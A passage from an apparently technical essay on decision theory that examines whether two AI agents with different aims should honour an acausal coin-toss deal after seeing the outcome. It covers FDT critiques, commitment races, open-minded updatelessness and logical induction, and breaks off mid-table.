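- They might apply the ideal theory exactly to simple problems and approximate it only for harder ones. They would then have to agree exactly on which problems were simple.
- Each might imagine that it is running the ideal theory and that the other's choice follows from it. Each would then expect the other to cooperate regardless, and would defect to take advantage of this.

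A commenter replied that the post takes the rules for drawing these models too seriously. People add logical variables to a model to help predict what happens when an agent decides, and different agents may reasonably draw them differently. This seems right but incomplete. If A and B share most of their reasoning, A can represent the shared part as a single variable and imagine changing it. But A then needs evidence that the shared part determines both choices, and its estimate of the link between them will be much like an EDT agent's.

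Yudkowsky and Soares also use a looser idea of similarity than the one in their formula. In one example, getting fit is worth $1,000,000 to an agent and would take a few dozen trips to the gym, while skipping a session is worth $1,000 to her. They argue that an FDT agent goes today because her decision next week will be similar. But by next week she will have observed other things, so the two decisions would be separate outputs under the formula. The example works if a decision can depend on what the two weeks have in common, and A needs the same assumption about B.

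Dai seems to have wanted UDT to work evidentially. According to remarks quoted in the 2022 post, he didn't accept FDT's emphasis on changing variables in a causal graph, and hoped for a method based on conditioning under uncertainty about logical facts. With such a method, UDT could keep the deal with a partner that was similar but not identical.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes learning agents that could represent this kind of similarity. They consider hypotheses in which other agents share some of their subroutines without being copies, so their beliefs about their own policies affect what they expect others to do. They also update on what they observe and choose the best response. If A were built this way, it could believe that B was very much like it and still keep all 100 units after heads.

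Evidence of similarity doesn't guarantee cooperation either. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* acknowledges that two agents with little computing power might overlook the correlation between them, or make some other mistake, even if both were trying to follow updateless EDT. Differences between their situations make such mistakes more likely. For an even split in the coin deal, A has to think B is more than 70.7 per cent likely to do whatever A does, but the two start out with different aims and observations.

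## Does an agent that already knows it must pay have a reason to?

Nearly everyone who writes about these problems agrees that A should bind itself if it can do so before it learns how the coin landed. Suppose someone offers A a lock that will send half the money to telescopes after heads, and A is sure that B will take the matching offer if A does. A should accept, because its expectation rises from 5 to 7.07. If the seller charges a fee, taken out of the 100 units before the two aims share what remains, A should still accept at any fee below 50.

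The disagreement is about whether A has any reason to pay if it neither bought a lock nor made a promise before the toss. A may never have thought about such deals until it saw heads. It now has 100 units and knows that B will never pay for any forests.

### An act, a disposition and a design

Some of the disagreement arises because some people ask whether it is good to be disposed to pay, while others ask whether the agent has a reason to pay once it knows its position. A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way, and it can be good to have even if some of the acts it produces are bad. For example, someone known for a bad temper may get cheated less often, but it would still be foolish for them to hit a police officer in anger.

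| Question | Who is choosing | Result in the coin deal |
|---|---|---|
| **Which act is rational?** | A, after seeing heads | Keeping, by 10 to 7.07, unless the tails world still counts |
| **Which disposition is best?** | Anyone comparing payers with keepers over both results | Paying, by 7.07 to 5 |
| **Which agent should one build?** | An engineer who wants forests | A payer if she hasn't seen the coin, a keeper if she knows it landed heads |

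Critics of paying can accept that payers do better on average, and that before the toss, someone who loves forests should build an agent that pays. They deny that this gives A a reason to pay after the coin lands heads. Defenders think the best disposition determines which act is rational, so A should do what the best kind of agent would do.

### Insurance that arrives too late

In a 2017 post from his series on acausal trade, Stuart Armstrong argued that an agent in this situation gains nothing by paying. He agrees with FDT about Newcomb's problem. A CDT agent that thinks about the problem in advance will rewrite itself to take one box, and he counts this instability as strong evidence against CDT. Oddly, the rewritten agent takes one box if Omega predicts its choice after learning about the change, but both boxes if Omega had already made the prediction.

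His argument against paying is about an agent that recognises the same links as FDT but chooses based on the consequences it can still bring about, much like updateful FDT.

1. If the agent thinks about counterfactual mugging before Omega turns up, it should rewrite itself into an agent that pays. Armstrong expects any reasonable agent to do this early.
2. If it first thinks about the problem when Omega announces tails, rewriting itself can no longer earn it anything. There may be arguments for paying from symmetry or from the nature of rationality, but there is none from profit. The agent was lucky to find out about the coin before it had committed itself, and has no reason to throw that luck away.
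3. An agent can't rewrite itself before it exists. Suppose Omega says there was an even chance that someone with very different values, which you find stupid, would have been born in your place. If the two of you could have negotiated beforehand, you might have made a deal. But from the first moment of your life, keeping such a deal would only cost you. "Never-existence insurance always arrives too late," as Armstrong puts it.

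Armstrong illustrates the second step with arithmetic. Omega now asks for $100 if 17 × 19 = 323, and would have rewarded you if the equation were false. For a moment you may not know whether it is true. Armstrong thinks you should use that moment to check instead of committing to pay while unsure. He says the same about facts you could recall with a little thought, such as something from a favourite book.

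The example is less clear than it looks. If you gave the equation a probability of one half, you would expect to gain $4,950 by committing before doing the multiplication, and nothing by checking first. Someone who would commit before a coin toss therefore needs a reason not to commit here. One possible reason is that 17 × 19 couldn't have been anything else, so no version of you could ever have collected the reward. But a coin can land either way, so this reason doesn't count against paying in the coin deal. The book example is closer to the coin deal in this respect, because the author could have written something different. However, you had already learned what the book said and only needed to recall it, whereas A had no way of working out how the coin would land.

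Armstrong allows some exceptions. An agent may benefit from agreeing if it can't tell whether it is the real agent or a simulation that someone ran before the real one existed. It may also benefit if many other agents have committed to the deal and will enforce it. If other possible worlds are real and we care about them, the deal is ordinary acausal trade, like the two-region deal.

How well the argument fits the coin deal depends on A's history. If A had years to think before the toss, Armstrong would say it should already have bound itself. His argument fits better if engineers first switched A on after the toss. It also fits the friendly AI in Alice's puzzle, which didn't exist until the coin had landed. But Alice existed before the toss, and she could have written a promise to help the other side into both programs. If human values have diminishing returns like A's, she would have had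 good reason to. So even when an agent is created too late to insure itself, its maker may have been able to do it.

A defender of paying can object that "no profit" means no profit by the updated probabilities, and whether A should use those probabilities is what is in dispute. Armstrong adds a point that doesn't depend on them. He says that even if FDT agents ought, in some abstract sense, to keep deals with people who never existed, an FDT agent that didn't keep them would never want to change its mind. Two agents could therefore treat such deals in opposite ways without either seeing a reason to become like the other.

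### What is still on the table

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz has a broader objection to FDT. He refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, which rejected it. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he published parts of his report and explained why he thinks the theory is wrong.

In one of Schwarz's cases, you can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting people, but not infallible. You are certain that you will never face anything similar again, so refusing won't deter anyone else. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay. Under FDT, you should refuse, because blackmailers rarely threaten people who would refuse. Schwarz replies that this blackmailer has already threatened you, so avoiding the threat "isn't on the table". He could say the same to A, because A can no longer get forests from B after the coin lands heads.

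Schwarz says neither side can prove its verdict on this case from neutral premises, and he doesn't claim that the case refutes FDT. But he disputes the claim that FDT agents do better, because that depends on what we measure. Among people who have already received the threat, those who pay do far better than those who refuse. Over whole lifetimes, refusers may do better because they receive fewer threats. An engineer who wanted to build a successful agent would care about whole lifetimes, but even she would be unwise to choose FDT if someone had set out to punish agents that use it.

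In the comments, Schwarz proposes comparing how well theories do across a wide range of decision problems, however those problems came about. He thinks selfish CDT agents generally win by this test, though he admits he can't prove it's the right test.

Schwarz's test gives an odd result in the coin deal. Payers and keepers see heads equally often, and keepers do better after heads. A has nothing to decide after tails, so a survey of decision problems leaves that outcome out, even though the whole benefit of being a payer comes after tails. Schwarz could answer that a theory of choice should concern only choices, but then his test doesn't measure how well each kind of agent does overall.

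One commenter under Schwarz's post defended FDT by arguing that most cases where it does worse are impossible. If the blackmailer never makes mistakes, nobody who would refuse to pay ever receives a threat. The commenter cited a claim by Soares that all decision-making power comes from being able to induce contradictions. On this view, a good decision algorithm works by making it contradictory for the algorithm to output a bad act. Schwarz replied that he had meant predictors who sometimes make mistakes. A defender could say that even a fallible predictor usually reasons correctly about the agent, and that the contradiction still arises whenever it does.

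This defence doesn't help A. Omega asks for $100 after tails whether or not it expects you to pay, and A receives its 100 units after heads regardless of what it will do with them. A can keep the units without contradicting anything it has seen. So thinking the alternative is impossible might give you a reason to refuse the blackmailer, or to leave the $1,000 in the transparent Newcomb problem, but no reason to keep the coin deal.

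Another reply, which a later commenter quotes, is that the person receiving the threat might be a hypothetical version of you. Schwarz answers that he is sure he is real, and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical. The idea could help A if B chose by running a detailed simulation of A after heads, because A might then be that simulation and could cause B to pay. But we stipulated only that A and B run the same procedure, so B need not simulate A. Armstrong once argued that it shouldn't matter whether a predictor simulates an agent or predicts it in some other way, but by the 2017 post he thought this was wrong.

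### Changing what the agent wants

Schwarz suggests that we can also make agents cooperate by changing what they care about. If a prisoner cares about her twin's sentence as much as her own, she stays silent even under CDT. An agent that is proud or vengeful enough refuses to pay blackmailers. For a world like ours, Schwarz would build a CDT agent that cares about what happens to others.

Suppose A also cared about telescopes, B's aim, and valued them k times as much as forests. After heads, A would prefer the agreed even split to keeping everything if k were above about 0.414. If A could choose any split, it would choose an even one only if it cared about both aims equally (k = 1).

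This A also gives money away regardless of what B would have done after tails, whereas an updateless A pays only if B's choice is suitably linked to its own. An engineer who wanted only forests would therefore have reason to prefer the updateless design.

Schwarz also objects to how FDT treats links between decisions. Suppose you know that having children would make you miserable, but you have reason to believe that your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, you probably wouldn't exist. You would rather exist miserably than not exist, so FDT tells you to have children. Schwarz concludes that FDT agents in this situation have much worse lives than CDT agents.

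In this example, your own existence serves as the return payment, and you already have it when you choose. Armstrong's point about never-existence insurance applies here too. The coin deal is less strange, because the forests after tails would be ones A doesn't already have. But after heads, A's payment can't produce them either.

### A bomb in plain sight

MacAskill, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), makes a similar objection with much higher stakes. You must take one of two boxes, Left or Right, and taking Right costs you $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated your choice. It put a bomb in Left if it predicted that you would take Right, and otherwise left the box empty. The predictor is wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases. You can see a bomb in Left.

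Under CDT and EDT, you should take Right and lose $100. Under FDT, you should take Left, although you know that you will burn slowly to death. The rationale is that if your algorithm chose Left, it would almost certainly have done so in the simulation too, and there would be no bomb.

Before you see the box, a policy of taking Left saves you $100 at a 10⁻²⁴ risk of a horrible death. People take much larger risks when they cross a road. A defender of FDT can say that you chose an excellent policy and were extraordinarily unlucky. MacAskill replies that FDT violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, which says that an agent who is certain of the outcome of each act should choose the one with the highest payoff.

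A violates the same principle if it pays after heads. A careful agent may never be completely certain how the coin landed, but A would need to give tails a probability of at least 29 per cent for an even split to be worthwhile.

The coin deal seems less absurd than the bomb case because a payer loses only 2.93, but it loses this half the time, not once in a trillion trillion. Intuitions about the bomb may come mostly from the horror of burning to death and the difficulty of imagining such a reliable predictor, so they may be weak evidence about a modest loss after a fair toss. But Guaranteed Payoffs applies equally to both cases, and anyone who thinks A should pay has to reject it. They can object that the principle ignores outcomes that still matter to the choice, but their opponents deny that those outcomes matter.

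### An agent that would rewrite itself

The main argument for paying is based on reflective consistency. An agent is reflectively consistent if examining its method of making choices gives it no reason to replace that method.

Before the toss, an updateful A would rewrite its rule if it could, or give up nearly half the money for a lock that would force it to pay, so it regards its present rule as defective by its own standards. A's love of forests doesn't change after the coin lands heads, and A had already considered that outcome and found that the best policy was to pay. It could follow that policy without buying the lock.

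If two agents face the same coin toss, and one must spend 40 units on a lock while the other can be relied on to pay without one, the second has a useful ability that the first lacks. It is harder to show that using this ability is rational once the coin has landed.

Before the toss, an updateful A would say that if the coin lands heads, keeping the money is worth more than paying. It says the same after seeing heads, so it hasn't quite changed its mind. It has dropped its plan to pay because the reason for the plan, B's payment after tails, is gone.

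Wanting to change a rule doesn't always show that the rule is wrong. Suppose an eccentric offers $1 million to anyone who takes a pill that makes them believe the earth is flat. Taking the pill might be sensible, but the belief would still be false. A defender can reply that the eccentric rewards a particular belief, while in the coin deal only A's behaviour matters, whatever reasoning leads to it. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly limit their claim that FDT does at least as well as its rivals to "fair" dilemmas, where the outcome depends only on what the agent does and would do.

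Schwarz doubts that anyone can define a fair dilemma without already favouring one theory. Someone who accepts CDT will say Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the result also depends on what is in the box, which the agent can't control. The same person could likewise say that A's result after tails depends on B. We need a view about which links matter before we can judge whether the comparison is fair.

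How an agent would rewrite itself also depends on the decision theory it starts with. A CDT agent has no reason to make itself pay B unless doing so causes B to pay too, but an updateful agent that recognises non-causal links does have a reason. Reflective consistency therefore supports the coin deal only for agents that already accept the non-causal link between A and B.

### Which side is arguing in a circle?

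Defenders say A should pay because payers do better on average. Critics can fairly call this argument circular, because the average includes the tails world, and the dispute is about whether A should still count that world after seeing heads.

The argument for not paying has the same problem. When critics say that A gains nothing by paying, they use probabilities that A has updated on seeing heads. A defender of paying can object that this assumes updating is the right way to choose. Any theory's recommendation will, unsurprisingly, look right when judged by that theory's own standard at the moment of choice.

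Defenders sometimes try to break this tie by arguing that we should judge a decision theory over all the cases that the problem describes. Omega's request makes sense only because the coin could have landed heads. Without that possibility, a stranger would just be asking you for $100. They add that people working out how to handle such problems don't know which cases they will face, so if decision theory is meant to guide choices we haven't yet made, we should prefer one that tells us to pay.

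This is a good argument for becoming someone who pays in future cases. It is less convincing for someone who faces the problem now and had no earlier chance to think about it. Someone who knows that the coin landed tails can rule out heads, even though the problem mentions it. A critic can also say that decision theory should guide present choices as well as future ones, so its purpose can't settle whether to pay.

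In the coin deal, then, the arguments for paying best support being disposed to pay. If A starts from its beliefs after heads and cares only about the forests that will exist, none of these arguments gives it a reason to pay. If it starts from its beliefs before the toss, it has no reason to choose a policy of not paying. As in Demski's other mixed-upside cases, whether A has a reason to pay depends on its prior.

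Both sides think it is better to be a payer, and that A should bind itself if it gets the chance. They disagree about whether paying is rational or is an irrational act that comes from a disposition worth having. For two people discussing the case from outside, this may be only a disagreement about a word. But A still has to choose whether to spend its 50 units on forests or telescopes, and agreeing on what to call each choice won't settle which one it should make.

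### Treating the theory as one of commitment

The sequence *Decision theory and metaphysics* suggests starting with commitments instead of arguing over which act is rational. It argues that the practical recommendations of updateless theories follow from an uncontroversial framework it calls "commitment theory", in which we ask what an agent should bind its future self to do. Someone who accepts CDT can find this useful without agreeing that A controls what B does or that outcomes that didn't happen are somehow real.

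The sequence goes on to argue that the full theory needs metaphysical claims, and that those claims are true. Some defenders of updatelessness may dislike conceding at the start that paying is irrational, when no one has shown that a better account of rationality is impossible.

Without naming particular problems, an agent could commit to doing whatever it would have been best to commit to earlier. If A does this before the toss, it can be bound to pay after heads even if it never imagined the coin deal. This partly answers Nesov's stipulation that you hear about Omega's game too late to prepare for it, since you might have made a general commitment years before.

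An older tradition in philosophy also defends keeping such commitments. Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* examines arguments that a rational agent can be resolute, meaning that it sticks to a plan that conflicts with its present preferences. On some of these arguments, it can be rational not to reconsider a plan. On others, it is rational to act in line with the most beneficial way of deliberating, even against one's preferences at the time.

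An argument against reconsidering could support paying if A decided to pay before the toss. It doesn't apply if A never made a decision, because A then has no plan to reconsider. Arguments about beneficial ways of deliberating might cover that case too, since A could follow the best procedure without having chosen it earlier. But they depend on inferring that an act is rational because a good procedure leads to it, and Schwarz rejects that inference. He also points out that Yudkowsky and Soares don't mention David Gauthier or Justin Fisher, who had already proposed theories closely resembling FDT. Fisher called his "disposition-based decision theory".

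### When the commitment begins

Suppose A has just seen heads and only now learns about general commitments. It expects to face 99 more independent coin deals and would like to keep those deals, but would rather not include the coin it has already seen. It expects a total of about 710 if it keeps all the money this time and honours the other deals, and about 707 if it also pays this time.

A can state this exception consistently by committing itself to every deal whose outcome it doesn't yet know. If the next coin lands heads, A will have to pay and can't make the same exception again, because it made the commitment before the toss.

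An agent with imperfect self-control might still have a reason to pay the first time. Honouring the other 99 deals gains it about 205 compared with making no deals. If it will honour either all of them or none, paying the 2.93 now is worthwhile when keeping the money would reduce the chance that it honours them all by more than about 1.4 percentage points. But this is a reason to practise keeping commitments, so it doesn't apply if A will never face another deal.

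Even partial information can shrink the deal. If a hint before the toss makes A 80 per cent sure of heads, and B would still match its gift, A gains most by committing to give only about 6 units. At 99 per cent, the best gift is about 0.01 units. An agent that waits for more evidence before committing may therefore find that the best remaining deal is very small.

This limits the commitment account but not a fully updateless theory. An updateless A with a prior of one half pays even if engineers build it after the coin lands heads. An updateful A built then will commit only to later deals, because it never had a chance to commit to this one while the result was unknown.

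What the engineers know matters in the same way. If they want forests and haven't seen the coin, they have good reason to build an A that pays, provided that B's makers, who want telescopes, will build a B that pays too. If they have already seen heads, they would lose 2.93 on this deal by building an A that gives tails a weight of one half. They could still tell A from the start that this coin landed heads and make it updateless about later coins.

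## From which state of ignorance should the agent choose?

An updateless A pays after heads because its prior probability of heads is one half. Under the earlier limits on an even split, A should pay only if that probability is below about 71 per cent, and B should pay only if its own prior probability of heads is above about 29 per cent.

Each agent applies its limit to its own prior, and the two priors needn't match.

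| A's prior for heads | B's prior for heads | No deal, for A | No deal, for B | Even split, worth 7.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 5 | Both accept |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 8 | 2 | A refuses |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 2 | 8 | B refuses |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 8 | 8 | Both refuse |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 2 | 2 | Both accept |

Disagreement about who will get the money doesn't prevent an even split if each agent thinks the other will probably get it. If each expects to get it, they will reject an even split but may still agree to a smaller transfer. For example, suppose each agent gives itself a 0.8 chance of getting the money and the other a 0.2 chance. If they agree that whoever gets it will give the other about 6 units, each agent's expected utility rises from 8 to 8.25.

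A also has to guess B's prior. Suppose A's prior is one half, and B pays only if A would pay and B's prior allows it. A should then pay only if it thinks the chance that B's prior allows payment is more than 41 per cent.

The prior also affects which terms both agents would accept. Suppose forests get a fixed share of the money whichever way the coin lands. If both agents give heads a probability of one half, A gains if that share is above 25 per cent and B gains if it is below 75 per cent. If both give heads 75 per cent, those limits rise to about 56 and 94 per cent.

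### Why one half?

If A looked for the most accurate prior after seeing heads, it would choose one that gave heads a probability of 1 and would abandon the deal, so A needs a standard other than accuracy. Demski (2024), in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, points out that descriptions of counterfactual mugging usually say that the coin has already landed. People who apply UDT to the problem then construct a prior in which the coin hasn't landed, and he thinks this step deserves much more study.

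If probabilities only describe what somebody knows, no coin is really fair, because each toss lands one way. Demski suggests calling a toss fair if it fits naturally into a series of tosses that comes out close to half heads, with no pattern he could exploit. That works for a coin, but a one-off event, such as the evolution of a particular species, is harder to assign to a series.

An agent can do better by choosing from a better-informed state. In an example from *Doubts about Updatelessness* (2018), an agent gets $2 if a bit is 1, provided a predictor determines that the agent would have paid $1 if the bit had been 0. The agent can first look at a second bit, which matches the first 75 per cent of the time. Always being willing to pay earns 50 cents on average, while looking first and being willing to pay only when the second bit is 1 earns 62.5 cents. The agent should therefore look, as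 long as the predictor keeps the second bit the same when it works out what the agent would have done.

This advice doesn't carry over to the coin deal, because a hint that A and B share changes what each will accept from the other, whereas Omega's offer stays the same whatever the agent learns. Suppose A and B both see a hint before the toss, and the hint is right 75 per cent of the time. If it points to heads, A expects 7.5 without a deal and turns down the even split. They might still agree that forests get 75 units however the coin lands, which is worth 8.66 to A and 5 to B, and do the reverse when the hint points to tails. Each then averages 6.83 across the two hints, less than the 7.07 each would have had by agreeing to the even split before seeing the hint.

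### When a calculation replaces the coin

In Dai's puzzle about the paperclip and staples maximizers, a digit of π decides who gets control. We can change the coin deal in the same way, so that A gets the money if some distant digit of π is even and B gets it if the digit is odd.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains the difference with a player named Alexei, who can hold an entire video game in his mind. He may be unsure which game he is playing, an empirical fact, but he knows how any given game would respond to his inputs, a logical fact. Most agents are unsure about both. An agent that doesn't know the digit needs only more time to work it out.

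Standard probability theory gives every provable statement a probability of 1, so it can't represent this kind of ignorance. Researchers often use logical induction instead, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it runs. Early on, it might give "the digit is even" a probability of about one half, and much later a probability close to 1, so choosing a prior requires choosing a stage of the calculation.

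In *Two Types of Updatelessness*, Demski asks how many primality tests an agent should use if a mugging depends on whether a large number is prime. To see how much this matters, suppose A gets the money if a randomly chosen six-digit number is prime, B gets it otherwise, and the number is in fact prime.

| What A and B have checked so far | Chance that the number is prime | Even split |
|---|---|---|
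| Nothing | 7.7% | B refuses |
| 2 and 5 don't divide it | 19.1% | B refuses |
| 3 doesn't either | 28.7% | B refuses |
| 7 doesn't either | 33.5% | Both accept |
| No prime below 200 does | About 74% | A refuses |
| No prime below 1,000 does | 100% | A refuses |

So A and B have a deal if they stop after dividing by 7, but not if they stop after dividing by 3, and it isn't clear why either would be the right place to stop.

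One could tell the agent to choose while the answer is still too hard for it to calculate. In a comment under Demski's post, cousin_it explained why an agent may be unable to follow this advice. In his model, the agent can find only short proofs. The predictor can find medium-length proofs, which are enough to predict the agent's act, but only a long proof can establish the coin's value. For each act, the agent looks for a short proof of what it would get under each value of the coin, and picks the act with the highest provable total. It can prove that paying brings a total of $10,000 − $100 = $9,900, so it pays.

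Unfortunately, the agent pays only because it can't work out what would happen if it refused. The predictor gives the reward if it can prove that the agent pays whenever it is asked. If a medium-length proof showed that the agent would never be asked, this would be trivially true of every agent, and even agents that would refuse would get the reward. We know that no such proof exists, but the agent doesn't, because, as cousin_it pointed out, an agent too weak to prove the coin's value also can't prove that the coin is hard.

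A commenter pointed out that an agent using logical induction doesn't need a proof that a calculation is hard. It could guess this from experience or from what it knows about cryptography. Cousin_it partly agreed, and suggested that the agent spend a short, fixed time choosing a program to run from then on. The reply was that after so little thought, the agent may have poor beliefs about everything else too, and so may choose a terrible program.

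It is also unclear what it would mean for a digit of π to be different. A coin could have landed tails without much else changing. But *Doubts about Updatelessness* points out that there are many ways to calculate a digit of π, and all of them would have to give the new answer. The mathematics behind them would then have to change too, and so on through all of mathematics. A therefore has no clear way to ask what B would have done if the digit had been odd.

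### Paying every week for the same coin

Demski imagines a counterfactual mugging that repeats every week forever. A coin lands tails and Omega asks you for $100, which you pay because you accept the argument for updatelessness. A week later Omega asks again, and explains that it is using the same coin toss. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000 for every week in which you would have paid after tails.

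Your prior still gives heads a probability of one half, so if paying was right in the first week, it is right every week. Demski suspects that many readers who were happy to pay at first will feel foolish by the hundredth week, when they will have paid $10,000. He expects them to feel even more uneasy if Omega uses a digit of π.

The coin deal can continue in the same way. Suppose the toss decides who gets 100 units this week and every week after. After heads, an updateless A gives up 2.93 in utility each week, or 293 over a hundred weeks. For each new week, A still rates honoring the deal above keeping all the units, by 7.07 to 5.

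A's prior might contain much stranger possibilities than the coin landing tails. An agent usually has to learn what situation it is in, so it needs a prior that gives some weight to many kinds of world. In Demski's example, the prior gives probability one half to Lizard World, where lizards value updateful behaviour for its own sake. They reward anyone whose policy is to choose as an updateful agent would. If the reward is big enough, an updateless agent on Earth refuses to pay Omega, because a policy of refusing earns it more in Lizard World.

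In the coin deal, a policy of paying gains A 2.07 on average on Earth. If Lizard World has a prior probability of L and its reward is worth R to A, A pays only if

(1 − L) × 2.07 > L × R.

When L is one half, any reward above 2.07 stops A from paying. If L is one in a million, the reward has to be about two million. But a broad prior includes an enormous number of odd worlds, and the reward may be that large in some of them. A can see that it is on Earth, but an updateless agent doesn't use this to lower the weight of Lizard World.

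In a dialogue by Demski, his opponent replies that an updateless agent gives up value in its own world only when it has a good reason. Demski answers that a reason according to the prior isn't always a good reason, because the prior may be bad. He imagines that we want to program an AI with the prior that humans endorse, and have narrowed it down to two candidates, one of which would lead to catastrophe. The AI could work out which is correct, and we would want it to use this knowledge rather than keep giving each candidate half the weight forever.

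Demski's opponent also argues that an agent that updates has a reason to make itself updateless. Demski replied in 2024 that he knew of no proof that updateless agents would leave themselves unmodified either. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) has since sketched a proof that an agent using UDT1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided that its payoff depends only on what it does and not on how it thinks. But the agent judges each modification by its existing prior, so the result applies equally to an agent with an absurd prior.

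### What learning costs

Suppose A works out the digit of π that the deal depends on. It can use the answer to win bets and help with other calculations, but it loses the deal if it also uses the answer to decide whether to pay.

An updateless agent can treat the digit as it treated the coin when the stranger offered a bet. It can use the digit to bet and ignore it when a payment is due. This works if the agent can foresee both uses, but a real agent will meet many situations it never thought about. It still has to decide in advance which choices may depend on what it learns, using a prior that may be poor. If it waited until it knew a fact before deciding whether to use it, that decision would already depend on the fact.

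This creates an incentive to commit early. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws out her steering wheel leaves the other with no sensible option except to swerve. If she waits to see what the other driver does, he may throw out his wheel first. If both drivers reason this way, they will both commit before they have thought about much else, and they will crash.

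A and B could end up in a similar race to set the terms. With a prior of one half, B gains from any deal that gives telescopes more than 25 per cent of the money. A could therefore commit to accepting no less than 74 per cent for forests, if it expected B to notice and give way. If B made the matching commitment first, or at the same time, their demands would add up to 148 per cent, so there would be no deal and each would again expect 5.

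### Revising the prior when a new possibility comes up

Macé, Clifton and SMK (2023) worry in *Open-minded updatelessness* that an AI in such a race might commit before it has thought of some important possibility. They propose that an agent should revise its prior when it becomes aware of a new possibility, but not when it receives ordinary evidence. The agent works out what probability it should have given the new possibility at the outset, then follows the policy that would have been best by that prior, as far as its past actions allow.

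A game of Chicken between Alice and a predictor illustrates the proposal. The predictor moves first, after working out how Alice would respond. If Alice's policy is to dare no matter what, a normal predictor swerves. A "crazy" predictor always dares, but Alice doesn't think of this kind until she sees her opponent dare.

Suppose that both players get 0 if they both swerve and −10 if they crash. If only one dares, that player gets 1 and the other gets −1. Let p be the probability that Alice now thinks she should have assigned to facing a crazy predictor. Always daring has an expected payoff of (1 − p) × 1 − p × 10 = 1 − 11p. If her policy is to swerve when her opponent dares, both kinds of predictor will dare, and she gets −1. She should swerve if p is above about 18 per cent.

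A normal predictor can take advantage of this. It dares so that Alice will think of crazy predictors and swerve. She then gets −1 against an opponent that would have swerved if she had been more closed-minded. She could avoid this by ignoring new possibilities whenever taking them seriously would let someone exploit her, but she would then sometimes follow a policy that she now thinks was bad from the start. Macé and colleagues show that in general an agent can't both always avoid exploitation and always follow the policy that is best ex ante, and they would accept some exploitation.

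In the coin deal, an open-minded A still pays after heads. It always knew that the coin could land heads, so seeing heads gives it no reason to revise its prior. In the weekly version, A keeps paying unless it thinks of something that changes the balance. For example, it might never have considered that B could be an agent that keeps its money whatever A does. Once A considers this possibility, it stops paying if it should have given it a probability above about 59 per cent. B can't contact A to suggest the idea, but a third party who wanted the money for something else could.

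The proposal may also help an A that had never thought about acausal deals before it saw heads. A would ask what prior it should have had, and one half is a natural answer for a coin. But this depends on how an agent should set its priors, which Macé and colleagues leave to some other theory. One rule they discuss is to keep the ratios between the probabilities of the old possibilities, so heads and tails stay equally likely if A realises that the coin could land on its edge. Critics of this rule note that a new possibility can favour one of the old ones. If A realises that someone who loves forests might have rigged the toss, heads should become more likely than tails.

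One commenter, who wrote the original post on commitment races, doubted that any of this ends the race. Agents could still commit to outrageous behaviour so that others would become aware of it, revise their priors and give in. One reply was that this works only with possibilities the others would have wanted to know about at the outset. That seems right, but it does little to help Alice.

### Updating after a delay

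According to the LessWrong wiki's entry on *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, last edited in May 2026, the term now covers the general aim of letting some probabilities change without fully updating on evidence. Demski's proposal, eventual learning, does this with a delay. At time t, the agent chooses the policy that is best by the beliefs it had at an earlier time, f(t). Since f(t) grows without limit, the agent eventually takes every observation into account.

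Suppose f(t) is always half of t. If A sees the coin land heads in week 10, it continues to choose by its beliefs from before the toss until week 20, so it pays for ten weeks and then keeps everything. If the toss happens in week 1,000, A pays for a thousand weeks. If a new coin is tossed every week, A always pays, because the beliefs it chooses by never include the latest toss. If the deal happens only once, A pays when the payment is due immediately, but not if the coin lands in week 10 and the payment is due in week 30.

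Under the same rule, A stops caring about Lizard World once enough time has passed since it saw that it was on Earth. But A then gives up the later part of any long deal. A and B would each expect 7.07 a week if they kept paying, but they expect only 5 a week once both stop. If A could bind itself before the toss, it would commit to paying forever, so it isn't reflectively consistent. Demski offers eventual learning mainly to show how badly an updateless agent can fail to learn, and doesn't claim that rationality requires it.

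Demski also considers leaving UDT unchanged and restricting the prior, so that an agent's actions in one possible world can affect its rewards in another only for a limited time. This would rule out the endless version of the coin deal, but A could still keep a temporary one. Demski's imagined opponent asks why reality should have such a limit, and he concedes that it might not.

A comment under his post suggests a more specific stopping point for a digit of π. A would stop paying on the day it would have found out the digit if Omega had never appeared. If A would otherwise have calculated the digit in three years, it would pay for three years. With an ordinary coin, A would probably never pay, because it would have noticed its 100 units straight away even without a deal.

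*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes the lack of updatelessness about computations as an obstacle for agents that use logical induction. Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, gets around this obstacle by having the agent run a logical inductor for a short time and use its rough beliefs to choose a policy. The policy determines how the agent acts on the beliefs that the inductor reaches after running for much longer.

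The agent pays in a mugging based on a digit of π as long as the digit is too hard for the early stage to calculate. But the early stage also gets more time as the agent grows more powerful. Suppose the early stage can calculate √n digits when the later stage can calculate n. If the ten-thousandth digit decides the coin deal, the later stage can calculate it once n reaches 10,000, but the early stage can't until n reaches 100 million. Between those two points, the agent pays despite knowing the digit. After that it stops, though it would still pay in a new deal that used a more distant digit.

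A slower early stage keeps A in more deals for longer, but it also takes longer to learn which policies are sensible. Demski sees this as a trade-off, and he calls the method a "dirty trick" because it doesn't determine how fast the early stage should grow. He adds that games between two such agents would probably turn out very differently if their early stages grew at different rates. B might be able to calculate a digit that A's early stage couldn't, and then B wouldn't pay.

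### Bargaining between hypotheses

Another approach is to treat the hypotheses in the prior as parties that have to reach an agreement. Demski credits the idea to Scott Garrabrant and the LessWrong user Diffractor. The usual tool is Nash bargaining, which *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* (2025) explains step by step. Each party's fallback is the best it could get alone. The parties rule out any joint outcome that would leave one of them worse off than its fallback, then choose the outcome with the highest product of their gains over their fallbacks.

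Demski tries this on a short repeated mugging. Omega will ask for $100 five times, you start with $500, and each side's fallback is $0.

| Times you pay | Final wealth if the coin favoured you | Final wealth if it didn't | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
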